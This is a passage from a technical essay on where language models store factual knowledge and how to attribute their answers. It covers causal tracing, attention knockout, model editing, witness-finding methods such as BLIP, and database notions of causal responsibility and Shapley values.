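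Every weight in $W$ takes part in every fact, so no fact has its own location in the matrix, but each fact does have its own term in the sum. Subtracting the term for Texas would remove "Austin" as its capital and shift the output for any other input by only about 0.03. Such a fact could therefore count as a record, although a search for its neurons would never find it. To subtract the term, an experimenter would need to know both of its vectors, and the matrix alone isn't enough to work them out. Real models also learn their vectors instead of drawing them at random, and similar inputs tend to get similar vectors, so removing the capital of Texas would probably change the output for Oklahoma by more than 0.03.

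Facts can also be stored outside the MLP layers. Nichani and colleagues designed a task in which a transformer must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the matching answer. They prove that a one-layer transformer can do this perfectly if it has enough weights in either its attention heads or its MLP. The method of Dai and colleagues examined only MLP neurons, so it would miss facts stored in attention. The proofs establish what weights can hold in a small artificial setting, but not how training arranges facts in a large model. Still, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, similarly summarise earlier research as showing that no single parameter encodes a fact and that recall comes from distributed patterns of activation.

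### Whether one can say which fact was active

Philosophers debated a version of this problem long before large language models existed. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) give an example in which a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief alone would have supported this conclusion. People ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which belief he used, even if he used both. Ramsey and colleagues call the underlying assumption propositional modularity, which holds that beliefs are separate, meaningful states that can each cause other beliefs and behaviour.

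They then trained a small network to judge whether 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", were true. It had four hidden units, and many of its weights contributed to every judgement. They trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no part of the second one corresponded to the extra statement.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out their argument in four steps, which in a slightly different order are:

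1. Ordinary talk of beliefs assumes that a particular belief can play a causal role in a particular inference.
2. A network with distributed storage has no separate part that represents a particular statement.
3. Without such a part, the representation of that statement cannot be said to play a causal role in what the network computes.
4. So if the best models of human thought are networks of this kind, the ordinary view of beliefs is false.

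Ramsey and colleagues defend only this conditional conclusion and take no position on whether human memory works this way. If the same reasoning holds for language models, the question of which stored fact a model used has no answer.

Egan accepts that many networks have no separate parts for statements, but she argues that a representation in such a network can still be a cause. She compares it to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which causes the condition even though the complex of chemicals that makes up the gene may have no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry. She also cites a small network by Forster and Saidel in which one can add or delete a single distributed representation. This example works only if the parts that change are truly distributed, which is open to dispute.

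The associative memory is a clearer case, because its facts share every weight and can still be separated. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden encoding of this sort would seriously undermine their argument, but in 1990 they saw no serious reason to think that networks like theirs had one. They discuss the comparison with a computer that scatters a sentence across its memory but can still erase that sentence alone.

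Other critics proposed that a belief is the pattern of activations that a statement produces in the hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues replied that people keep a belief for years without thinking about it, but an activation pattern lasts only while the network is processing the statement. A language model's activations are also temporary, unlike whatever it stores.

Even if facts are stored separately, it can be hard to tell which one was active. The philosopher Andy Clark suggested that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Stich replies in *Do True Believers Exist?* that this test fails for Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train, but without it would have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test would wrongly imply that the train belief played no part.

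Why-provenance avoids the problem because it needs no record of which fact was active. If we leave aside what the butler said, it would list the hotel belief and the train belief as two separate witnesses. It does require facts that an experimenter can remove one at a time.

Different experiments bear on the first three steps:

| Step | Experiment | Result that would count against the step |
|---|---|---|
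| 1. Particular beliefs play causal roles | Describe cases like Clouseau's to people and ask whether there must be an answer about which belief he used | Many people see no need for one |
| 2. Facts have no separate parts | Remove one fact and test many others, including closely related ones | Only answers that depend on that fact change |
| 3. Without separate parts, facts have no causal role | Find a distributed representation of one fact and change its content during a run | The answer changes to match, on some prompts but not on others |

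The third experiment replaces a representation instead of deleting it, because a backup can still produce the same answer after a deletion. If replacing the model's representation of Texas with that of California changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the route through the state must have been active. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Haiku used two routes for the Dallas question, which suggests that it is possible to determine which routes a modern network used, at least for activations.

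### The reversal curse

The record (Texas, Austin) can be used to look up either the capital of Texas or the state whose capital is Austin, but a language model may be able to retrieve a fact in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models failed when asked who composed Abyssal Melodies. There was a similar gap for real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models could reverse a statement that appeared in the prompt, so the difficulty was specific to facts learned in training.

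The associative memory shows how this could happen. Its term for Texas turns the input vector for Texas into the output vector for Austin. The input vector for Austin is nearly perpendicular to the one for Texas, so multiplying the matrix by it gives only noise. Answering the reverse question would take a second term, with Austin as the input and Texas as the output. In a database, these would be two records, each searchable by only one column.

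Edits to a model's weights show a similar asymmetry. Niu and colleagues describe a version of GPT-2 after an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada. It completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Replacing a single database record would have changed both answers. (The edited model also continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", but this is weaker evidence, because a database could list Rome for both countries.)

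GPT-4 is several generations old, but better scores from current models would be hard to interpret. Their training text may state the same fact in both directions, so they could have stored two one-way facts. A model that reasons in writing could also list likely celebrities and retrieve the parents of each until it found a match. A better test would remove the fact in one direction and check whether the other direction remains. Until a given fact has been tested this way, it is safer to count the two directions as separate records.

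### When a model knows a fact

Before looking for a fact in the weights, researchers have to decide whether the model knows it. Dai and colleagues used a simple criterion from earlier research, that a model knows a fact if it correctly fills in the blank in a sentence stating it. But a model can answer correctly without knowing the fact. Nichani and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer goes through an early stage of training in which its answer depends only on the relation. Asked for the capital of France at that stage, the model would guess among capitals in general and sometimes answer "Paris".

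Fierro and colleagues (2024) offer a stricter criterion. As Brink and colleagues summarise it, a model knows a fact if it reproduces the fact consistently. Consistency matters because earlier studies found that factual recall varies substantially with the prompt's language, wording and form. Niu and colleagues extend this requirement to synonyms, so a model that knows that dentists treat toothache should also know that they treat tooth pain.

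Brink and colleagues used a more lenient test. To sort names from Wikipedia into those a model could recall and those it could not, they counted a name as known if any of three prompt formats produced it. About half of the names passed for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The lenient rule suited their purpose because they wanted to be sure that the "unknown" names were unavailable from the weights. An auditor who wants to say that a conclusion rests on a stored fact would worry instead that the model might not reliably have the fact. The choice of rule can matter a lot. If a model had an independent 50% chance of answering each of three prompts correctly, it would pass the "any" rule 87.5% of the time but a rule requiring all three correct answers only 12.5% of the time.

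Consistent answers still don't show that a model stores a single record of a fact, because it could have learned each wording separately. Dai and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only neurons that mattered for most wordings, but they checked only MLP neurons. For the Dallas prompt, an experimenter would want Haiku to answer Austin when asked for the capital of Texas in several wordings, and to give different capitals for other states. The questions should name the state and ask for the capital, because the conclusion depends on recalling the fact in that direction.

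## Where-provenance and causal tracing

Where-provenance points to the database cells from which a query copied a value, but it is less clear what it would mean to say where a language model got an answer. If a model says that the Space Needle is in Seattle, "where" could mean at least three things:

| Meaning of "where" | For the answer "Seattle" |
|---|---|
| Source of a copy | The place from which the model moved "Seattle" to the end of the prompt |
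| Place of storage | The weights that hold the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle |
| Place of availability | The layer and token position at which the model has retrieved "Seattle" during a run |

The best-known method of looking for facts in a model is causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It comes closer to measuring where facts become available than where the model stores them, although people often describe its results as showing where they are stored.

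### Three runs of the model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The method runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter saves its activations.
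2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings (the starting vectors) of the tokens in "Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, so the model loses much of the information about which landmark the prompt names.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter keeps the noise but puts back one clean state, at one layer and one token position. The model then computes everything after that as usual.

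If $P[o]$ is the probability of the correct answer in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ is its probability in the corrupted run, the total effect of the noise is

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

The indirect effect of the state at position $i$ and layer $l$ is the amount of probability that restoring it brings back:

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

This is a form of denoising, so it tests sufficiency and not necessity.

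Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, using ten samples of noise for each. The noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The largest indirect effects were in two places, the last token of the subject and the last token of the prompt:

| What they restored | Position | Average indirect effect |
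|---|---|---|
| The whole state at layer 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 points |
| MLP outputs in ten layers around layer 17 | Last token of the subject | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs in ten layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs in ten layers around layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | About 8 points |

A strong effect at the end of the prompt is expected, because the model makes its prediction there. The effect at the subject was a new finding. At the end of "Space Needle", the model has no access to the later words "is in downtown", so it cannot use the fact that the prompt is about a location. Whatever it retrieves at that point has to be useful for many possible questions about the Space Needle.

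The table gives only a rough location. Restoring the MLP output of a single layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time. A peak at layer 17 could therefore reflect any of layers 13 to 22. The averages also hide exceptions. For example, when the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the important token was "Windows", the first word of the name.

### From the subject to the answer

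Causal tracing shows which states can restore an answer but not how information travels between them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this movement in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They used attention knockout, which prevents one position from attending to another over several consecutive layers. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". Their results suggest that recall has three stages.

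The first is subject enrichment, in which the early MLP layers add information about the subject at its last token. Geva and colleagues examined this information by converting the model's state at that token into a ranking of the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Cancelling the outputs of early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

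The next stage, relation propagation, brings information from words such as "is owned by" to the last token. Blocking this flow reduced the probability of the correct answer by 35% to 45%. In the final stage, attribute extraction, the last token attends to the enriched subject and picks out the attribute that fits the relation. Blocking this attention in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60%.

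Attention layers did most of the extraction. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's output had the model's final answer as its top token for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. This is consistent with causal tracing, which found that MLPs matter most at the subject and attention matters most at the end of the prompt.

The stages are not completely separate. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some information about the subject had already reached the words after it, so a model can extract part of the answer from those words too. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject would miss this indirect route.

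### Other model families

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are old models with similar designs. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated the tests on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 prompts per model. The DeepSeek models were Qwen and LLaMA models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last token of the subject had the largest effect, as in the original study. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models based on them, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, and in some of these models it had a larger effect than restoring the MLP outputs. In most Qwen models, blocking early attention sharply reduced the number of words related to the subject among the top predictions.

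Another test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored a clean state at the subject but held the outputs of selected attention or MLP layers at their corrupted values, a procedure called severing. They chose the layers in which the tracing effects were most concentrated:

| Model | Loss of effect after severing attention | Loss of effect after severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
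| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 84% |

MLPs therefore remained important in Qwen. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates the importance of attention, because information can bypass a severed layer. They conclude that Qwen stores many facts in early attention layers.

Another explanation fits both results. A name such as "Space Needle" has several tokens, and attention must combine them at the last token before an MLP can look up the full name. Blocking early attention would disrupt this step and harm recall even if the MLPs held all the facts. Meng and colleagues considered a similar explanation for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, where early attention also mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. Both models have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL, so they may have to assemble the name in only one or two layers.

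Later results support the importance of the MLPs. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in larger LLaMA and Qwen models and found the main effect in early-to-middle MLPs in both, with a secondary contribution from early attention in Qwen. They also tested two diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. In these models, the subject's tokens can attend to the words after them, yet the largest effect was still at the subject's last token, though it was weaker. For facts the models gave a probability of at least 0.9, the best restoration recovered 86% of the lost probability in LLaMA and 49% in LLaDA, the diffusion model of similar size.

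The general claim that MLPs retrieve information at the subject has therefore held up fairly well, but claims about the exact layers have not. *Moir* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning (further training to follow requests).

### What causal tracing measures

Causal tracing changes activations and leaves the weights alone. It could still reveal where a model stores a fact if the layer with the strongest effect were always the one that held the fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It traced the location of the Eiffel Tower with three prompts:

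| Prompt | Layer located by tracing |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

The weights were the same each time. The gap between layers 16 and 20 is hard to explain even if the model has several copies of the fact and uses different ones for different wordings. Both of those prompts begin with "The Eiffel Tower", and tokens in this kind of model can't attend to later ones. The model therefore computes the same states for the name in both prompts, and any lookup at the name must happen in the same layers. The gap must have another cause, such as how the later words use those states or chance differences in the noise.

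Tracing is better described as measuring availability, but a high effect does not always mean that the model has retrieved the fact. If the subject is a single token, restoring its embedding before the first layer removes all the noise and fully recovers the answer, even though the model has not looked anything up yet. Restoring a state can recover the answer either because the state already contains the answer or because it contains the subject's name, which later layers can use to look up the answer.

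Meng and colleagues separated these cases by severing the MLPs at the subject. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that they had supplied the name as input to later MLPs. States from higher layers kept most of their effect, so they probably already held the information that the rest of the model used.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured availability more directly. They copied the subject's state at one layer into every later layer, which stopped the model from processing the subject further, and found the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. Across 2,000 prompts per model, this layer averaged 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

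Even this layer alone was not always enough. When Hochman and colleagues kept that state but replaced all the subject's earlier states with those from a prompt about something else, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of the prompts. In those cases, later words had apparently also drawn on the subject's earlier states. A fact can therefore become available through several layers together, without first appearing at any single one.

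For the Dallas prompt, the route through Texas and the direct association with Austin both start from the word "Dallas". Noise on that word disrupts both routes, and restoring an early state repairs both, so a large effect would not show which one the model had used.

### Copying and computing

A query that copies a cell has its closest match in an attention head that moves an attribute to the last token. As Zhang and colleagues explain, besides weighting the positions it reads from, a head multiplies whatever it reads by a fixed matrix. At the last position $t$, the output is

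$$h_t = \sum_j a_{tj}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $a_{tj}$ is the weight on position $j$, $x_j$ is the state there and $W_{OV}$ is the matrix.

Suppose the state at the end of "Space Needle" contains a vector for "Seattle". If an attention head puts nearly all its weight on that position, and its matrix preserves the vector in a form the model can read out, the head has in effect copied "Seattle". An experimenter could then give that position and layer as the answer's where-provenance. "Seattle" might be decodable from several states, but, as in a database, the source would be the one the head copied from.

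Real attention heads often do more than copy. Geva and colleagues compared the answer's rank in the subject's state with its rank after extraction, which was first by definition. Its average rank before extraction was 999.5 in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The ranking is only an approximate reading of an intermediate state, and a few very low-ranked answers could heavily skew the average. Still, the result suggests that attention usually selects and strengthens an attribute instead of passing on one that is already prominent.

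Some attention heads may supply the attribute themselves. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked a token of the subject directly to the answer. Such a head might read only the name "Space Needle" from the subject's position and produce "Seattle" from its own weights. It would then be looking up a fact, and the position it read from would not be the source of the value.

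The comparison with copying fits MLP layers less well. When a matrix $W$ multiplies a vector $x$, each number in the result is

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j$$

In general, this is a number that appears in neither $W$ nor $x$, just as the average boat price of \$300 was not in any cell of the database. In an associative memory, every weight takes part in every fact, so where-provenance would return either the whole matrix or nothing, and neither would identify the fact.

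A trail of copies can lead from the end of the prompt back to the subject, but it usually stops there because the model computed the value at that position. In a database, the trail continues to a stored cell.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

If causal tracing locates stored facts, it should help people choose which weights to change. Meng and colleagues used average tracing results to choose which layer to edit with their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats one matrix in an MLP layer as an associative memory and adds a single outer product to it, so that the vector for a subject retrieves a new value.

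Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing predicts the best layer for editing an individual fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and measured the tracing effect of its MLPs at different layers. They then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact, such as placing the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden, and repeated the edit at nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured success by how much the edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

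They used regression to see how much of the variation in success each factor explained:

| Predictor | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

After accounting for which layer was edited, the tracing effect explained only another 0.1% of the variance in editing success. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit.

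These figures need care because ROME worked at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% may reflect the failure of edits at the last layer. Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all combinations, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2%.

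The relationship was clearest when editing was made as similar as possible to tracing, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the true answer anyway. Tracing then explained about another 3% for the fine-tuning methods. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the traces to choose a layer.

These results refute the assumption that the layer with the strongest trace for a fact is the best one to edit, but they do not show that the traces are wrong. Hase and colleagues say that tracing and editing answer different questions, and they credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME also works best on average. Their experiments covered short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the relationship could differ in larger models.

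Tracing can look more useful when results are averaged over many facts. In the diffusion model LLaDA, Park and Jo found a rank correlation of 0.98 between the layers where tracing had the strongest effects and the layers where editing worked best. The match was much weaker in Dream, their other main model. Even a perfect match between averages would not contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether differences between individual facts help to choose which layer to edit.

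An edit can succeed in a layer that does not seem to hold the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that this can happen because a change in one layer can override information that other layers supply. Hochman and colleagues point out that recall takes several steps, so an edit may work by changing a necessary step instead of the stored fact.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a more specific mechanism by which a ROME edit could succeed in many layers, whether or not they play any part in recalling the fact. In GPT-2 XL, changing an MLP activation along one carefully chosen direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Replacing the layer's whole activation with the one from a prompt about the Colosseum had almost no effect, so the layer did not normally determine the answer. The smaller change had activated a pathway that is usually dormant. A ROME edit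 is approximately equivalent to a change of this kind, so it could work the same way.

This also weakens the opposite inference, that a successful edit shows where something was stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed this for truthfulness rather than for individual facts. They optimised changes to 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, selecting heads that seemed to represent truthfulness, and the model's answers improved about as much as with fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to those heads. But optimised changes to 16 random heads often worked as well. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each as effective as the unrestricted fine-tuning.

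To claim that a layer stores a fact, researchers therefore need to compare that layer with others. Even then, a backup route could hide the effect of removing the fact. Hochman and colleagues found alternative sets of layers that could retrieve the same fact for 80.1% of prompts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. They could not tell whether the models use these alternatives in ordinary runs.

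## Why-provenance: which facts are sufficient, and how much each matters

Even if nobody can tell which of several routes a model used to reach an answer, it may be possible to find out which routes would have been enough. Why-provenance does this for databases. For a model, the matching definition is that a set of facts is a witness if the model still gives the answer when only those facts are available:

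$$\text{Wit}(M, q, a) = \{\, S \subseteq F : M_S(q) \equiv a \,\}$$

Here $F$ is the set of all facts, $M_S$ is the model with only the facts in $S$ available, $q$ is the question and $a$ is the original answer. The sign $\equiv$ means that two answers are the same, even if they are worded differently.

The hard part is making the other facts unavailable. An experimenter can delete them if they are sentences in a prompt, but it is much less clear what to do if they are stored in the weights.

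### Finding witnesses in a prompt

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, apply this kind of definition to text in the prompt. They work with journalists who use language models to extract officers' names from police records. One case file can run to 35 pages, so journalists need to know which sentences to read to check a name. They define a verifiable provenance as a selection of sentences that leads the same model to an equivalent answer when it is asked the same question. When the wording differs, another language model judges whether the answers are equivalent. Such judges were right about 94% of the time on 2,000 labelled pairs of sentences.

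There are two quick ways to choose the sentences. One is to search for passages close in meaning to the question by comparing embeddings, which here are vectors that represent whole passages. The other is to ask a model which sentences support the answer. Lin and colleagues tried both on five datasets of 500 questions each, and both often chose sentences that did not reproduce the answer:

| How the sentences were chosen | Average share that reproduced the answer |
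|---|---|
| Embedding search, top 1% of the text | 16% |
| Embedding search, top 5% | 37% |
| Embedding search, top 10% | 63% |
| Named by Gemini 2 Flash | 53% |
| Named by GPT-4o mini | 65% |
| Named by GPT-4o | 74% |

These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at naming the sentences they need. A selection can fail just because it leaves out one necessary sentence, even if all the sentences it includes are relevant.

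Lin and colleagues' method, BLIP, has two phases. The first, pruning, splits the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. It then adds blocks in that order until the model reproduces the answer. If this takes too many blocks, BLIP switches to a binary search for the number needed.

The second phase, refinement, deletes sentences from the remaining text, starting at the end. Each time the answer stays the same, BLIP doubles the number of sentences it tries to delete next. If the answer changes, it restores the sentences and goes back to deleting one. It stops when it cannot remove any single sentence without changing the answer. Starting at the end saves money because successive prompts begin with the same text, so the model can reuse its computation for that text.

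BLIP checks every deletion by running the model again, so its selections always reproduce the answer. Its advantage over a simple search is that it needs far fewer runs. On scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens, the recommended version kept 3.3% of the text, took eight seconds and cost 1.3 times as much as answering the question once. Deleting one sentence at a time from the full paper took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as answering once. BLIP can also look for alternative selections, but it is not guaranteed to find them all.

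### When more text removes the answer

Lin and colleagues warn that a witness can be misleading when the answer is an average. If a model correctly gives 3 as the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the smallest witness is {3}, because that number alone is enough to reproduce the answer. Yet 3 is the only one of the five numbers whose removal would leave the average unchanged.

We can use the same numbers to see why Lin and colleagues need two definitions of a smallest set. The average of {1, 2, 4, 5} is also 3, and the set is minimal in their sense because removing any one number changes the average. It is not strictly minimal, because it contains a smaller set, {1, 5}, with the same average. BLIP guarantees only a minimal set, so it can stop at {1, 2, 4, 5}.

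The two definitions coincide when a task is strongly monotone, meaning that a sufficient selection stays sufficient when sentences are added. To test how close real tasks come to this, Lin and colleagues took a minimal selection for each question and tried 100 random larger selections that contained it. On average, 88% to 94% of the larger selections reproduced the answer, depending on the model. These figures are averages over selections, so they don't measure the share of tasks that are strongly monotone, although Lin and colleagues describe them that way. If every question failed on ten of its 100 selections, the average would be 90% even though no task was strongly monotone.

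They also define a weaker property. A task is weakly monotone if, for any sufficient selection, the remaining sentences can be added one at a time in some order that keeps the answer at every step. Starting from a minimal selection, they found such an order in about 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

Lin and colleagues state that for weakly monotone tasks, every minimal selection is strictly minimal. This does not follow from their definition. Suppose a text has four sentences, and the only sufficient selections are {1}, {1, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and the whole text. Each can grow into the whole text one sentence at a time while staying sufficient, so the task is weakly monotone. But {1, 2, 3} is minimal without being strictly minimal, because it contains {1}. The high rate of weak monotonicity is therefore reassuring but does not guarantee that BLIP has found the smallest explanation.

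### What is enough for a model and for a person

A selection can be enough for the model to reproduce an answer without giving a person any reason to believe it. In one example from Lin and colleagues, the question is when a certain paper appeared, and the model can reproduce the correct year from a reference-list entry for a different paper. That entry doesn't corroborate the answer, in the opening section's sense. Lin and colleagues leave it to a person to tell which selections corroborate the answer, because the model can reproduce it from either kind.

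They also asked eight people to judge BLIP's selections for questions about police, legal, scientific and financial documents. Participants gave the selections an average rating of 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, and 82% of the time they thought a selection contained the right amount of information. Some of the others had too little context, such as one that identified an officer as "involved" but left readers unsure whether he had used force. Others had too much, such as a mention of Amazon that the model needed but readers could have inferred.

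A model may also need less of the text than a reader does because it already has the information in its weights, as in the pandas example from Trinh and colleagues. The smallest witness in the prompt can then be the empty set, which shows only that the answer didn't depend on the supplied text.

### Making stored facts unavailable

An experimenter can change a database's records without changing the query, but a model's weights contain both its facts and its ability to use them. If Haiku's weights contained only the two facts about Texas, it could not process the question. The definition of a witness therefore needs a way to hold some of the model's knowledge fixed.

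*The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) divides database records into endogenous ones, which are possible causes, and exogenous ones, which are fixed background. The person asking the question chooses the division. For a language model, the endogenous facts could be a short list of candidates, with everything else in the weights as background. A set of candidates would then be a witness if the model still gave the answer with every other candidate unavailable.

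The result depends heavily on which facts are on the list. If the list for the Dallas prompt contained the two Texas facts but omitted the direct association, that association would always remain available. The empty set would then be enough to produce "Austin", so neither Texas fact would appear in a minimal witness. An auditor who overlooks one route could wrongly conclude that the other is irrelevant.

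There are at least three ways to make a candidate fact unavailable:

| Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Train a model without the fact | Each subset needs its own training run, and a different run may also change how the model uses the remaining facts |
| Delete the fact from the trained weights | The deletion may be incomplete or may damage other facts |
| Replace the activations that carry the fact | The same activations may carry many other facts |

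For a small experiment with invented facts, the cleanest method would be to train a separate model on each subset of the facts, but ten facts would require 1,024 models.

Replacing activations takes much less computation. Hochman and colleagues used a version of this method to test whether one of the subject's states was enough for an answer, but their test did not show which facts that state contained. Research on circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a behaviour, has the same limitation. Researchers can identify a sufficient set of attention heads or neurons, but they need a further argument to connect those components to facts.

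### Causes and responsibility

A list of witnesses does not rank the facts in it. Meliou and colleagues adapted definitions of causation by Joseph Halpern, Judea Pearl and Hana Chockler to give each record a score. In the simplest case, a record is a counterfactual cause of an answer if deleting that record alone removes the answer.

This is too strict when there are alternatives, so they add a broader notion. A record is an actual cause if one can first delete some other records, without losing the answer, and thereby turn it into a counterfactual cause. The records deleted first are a contingency set, written $\Gamma$. Only endogenous records can belong to it. The responsibility of a record $t$ depends on the size of the smallest contingency set:

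$$\rho_t = \frac{1}{1 + \min_\Gamma |\Gamma|}$$

A counterfactual cause needs no prior deletions, so its responsibility is 1. A record that is not a cause under any contingency has responsibility 0.

Meliou and colleagues illustrate this with a query to a film database for the genres of films directed by someone called Burton. The user is thinking of Tim Burton, who is known for dark fantasy, and is surprised to find "Musical" in the results. Three directors called Burton made musicals. David made two, Humphrey made three, and Tim made *Sweeney Todd*. Making "Musical" depend on *Sweeney Todd* requires deleting at least two other records, those of David and Humphrey, so the film's responsibility is 1/3.

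*Manon Lescaut*, one of Humphrey's films, has a responsibility of only 1/5, because the query's answer depends on it only after his two other musicals and the records of David and Tim are deleted. The three directors each score 1/3, which helps show that the query was ambiguous. The ranking puts Tim Burton's one musical and the three directors who share his surname ahead of the less informative films.

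In the Dallas database, no record is a counterfactual cause of "Austin". Deleting $l$ (Dallas is in Texas) or $c$ (Austin is the capital of Texas) leaves the direct record $d$, and deleting $d$ leaves the other two. But each record becomes decisive after one other deletion, so all three have a responsibility of 1/2:

| Record | Smallest contingency set | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
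| $l$ | $\{d\}$ | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| $c$ | $\{d\}$ | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| $d$ | $\{l\}$ or $\{c\}$ | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The last column gives each record's Shapley value, a concept from game theory that divides credit among the members of a group. If we add the three records to an empty database one at a time, the record that makes "Austin" appear gets the credit. A record's Shapley value is the fraction of the possible orders in which it gets the credit.

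The three facts can be added in six orders. In the four orders where $d$ comes first or second, $d$ completes the answer. In the other two, $l$ and $c$ produce the answer before $d$ is added, so the credit goes to whichever of them came second, which is $l$ in one order and $c$ in the other. The values are therefore 2/3 for $d$ and 1/6 each for $l$ and $c$.

The direct record gets more credit because it is enough by itself, whereas $l$ helps only in combination with $c$. Responsibility does not reflect this difference because it depends only on the fewest deletions needed to make a record decisive, which is one for each of the three. The gap in credit grows as the indirect route gets longer. With four facts in that route instead of two, the Shapley value of $d$ would be 4/5 and that of each of the four would be 1/20, but all five would still have a responsibility of 1/2.

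The two scores suit different purposes. Shapley values add up to 1, so they can serve as shares of the credit. Responsibilities do not, and in this example they add up to 1.5. A fact's responsibility shows how many other facts would have to be deleted before the answer depended on that fact. An auditor who suspected that $c$ was false might dismiss it because of its low Shapley value, even though the answer would depend on $c$ if $d$ were deleted.

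Neither score shows which route produced the answer on a particular occasion. *Why So? or Why No?* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues) discusses a standard example in which Alice and Bob each throw a rock at a bottle. If either rock is enough to break the bottle and both count equally, both throws are causes. If Alice's rock gets there first and Bob's has no effect, only her throw is a cause. In both versions, the bottle breaks exactly when at least one of them throws, so tests that remove one throw or both cannot distinguish the versions. Distinguishing them also requires knowing what happened between the throws and the breaking of the bottle.

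### Self-repair in networks

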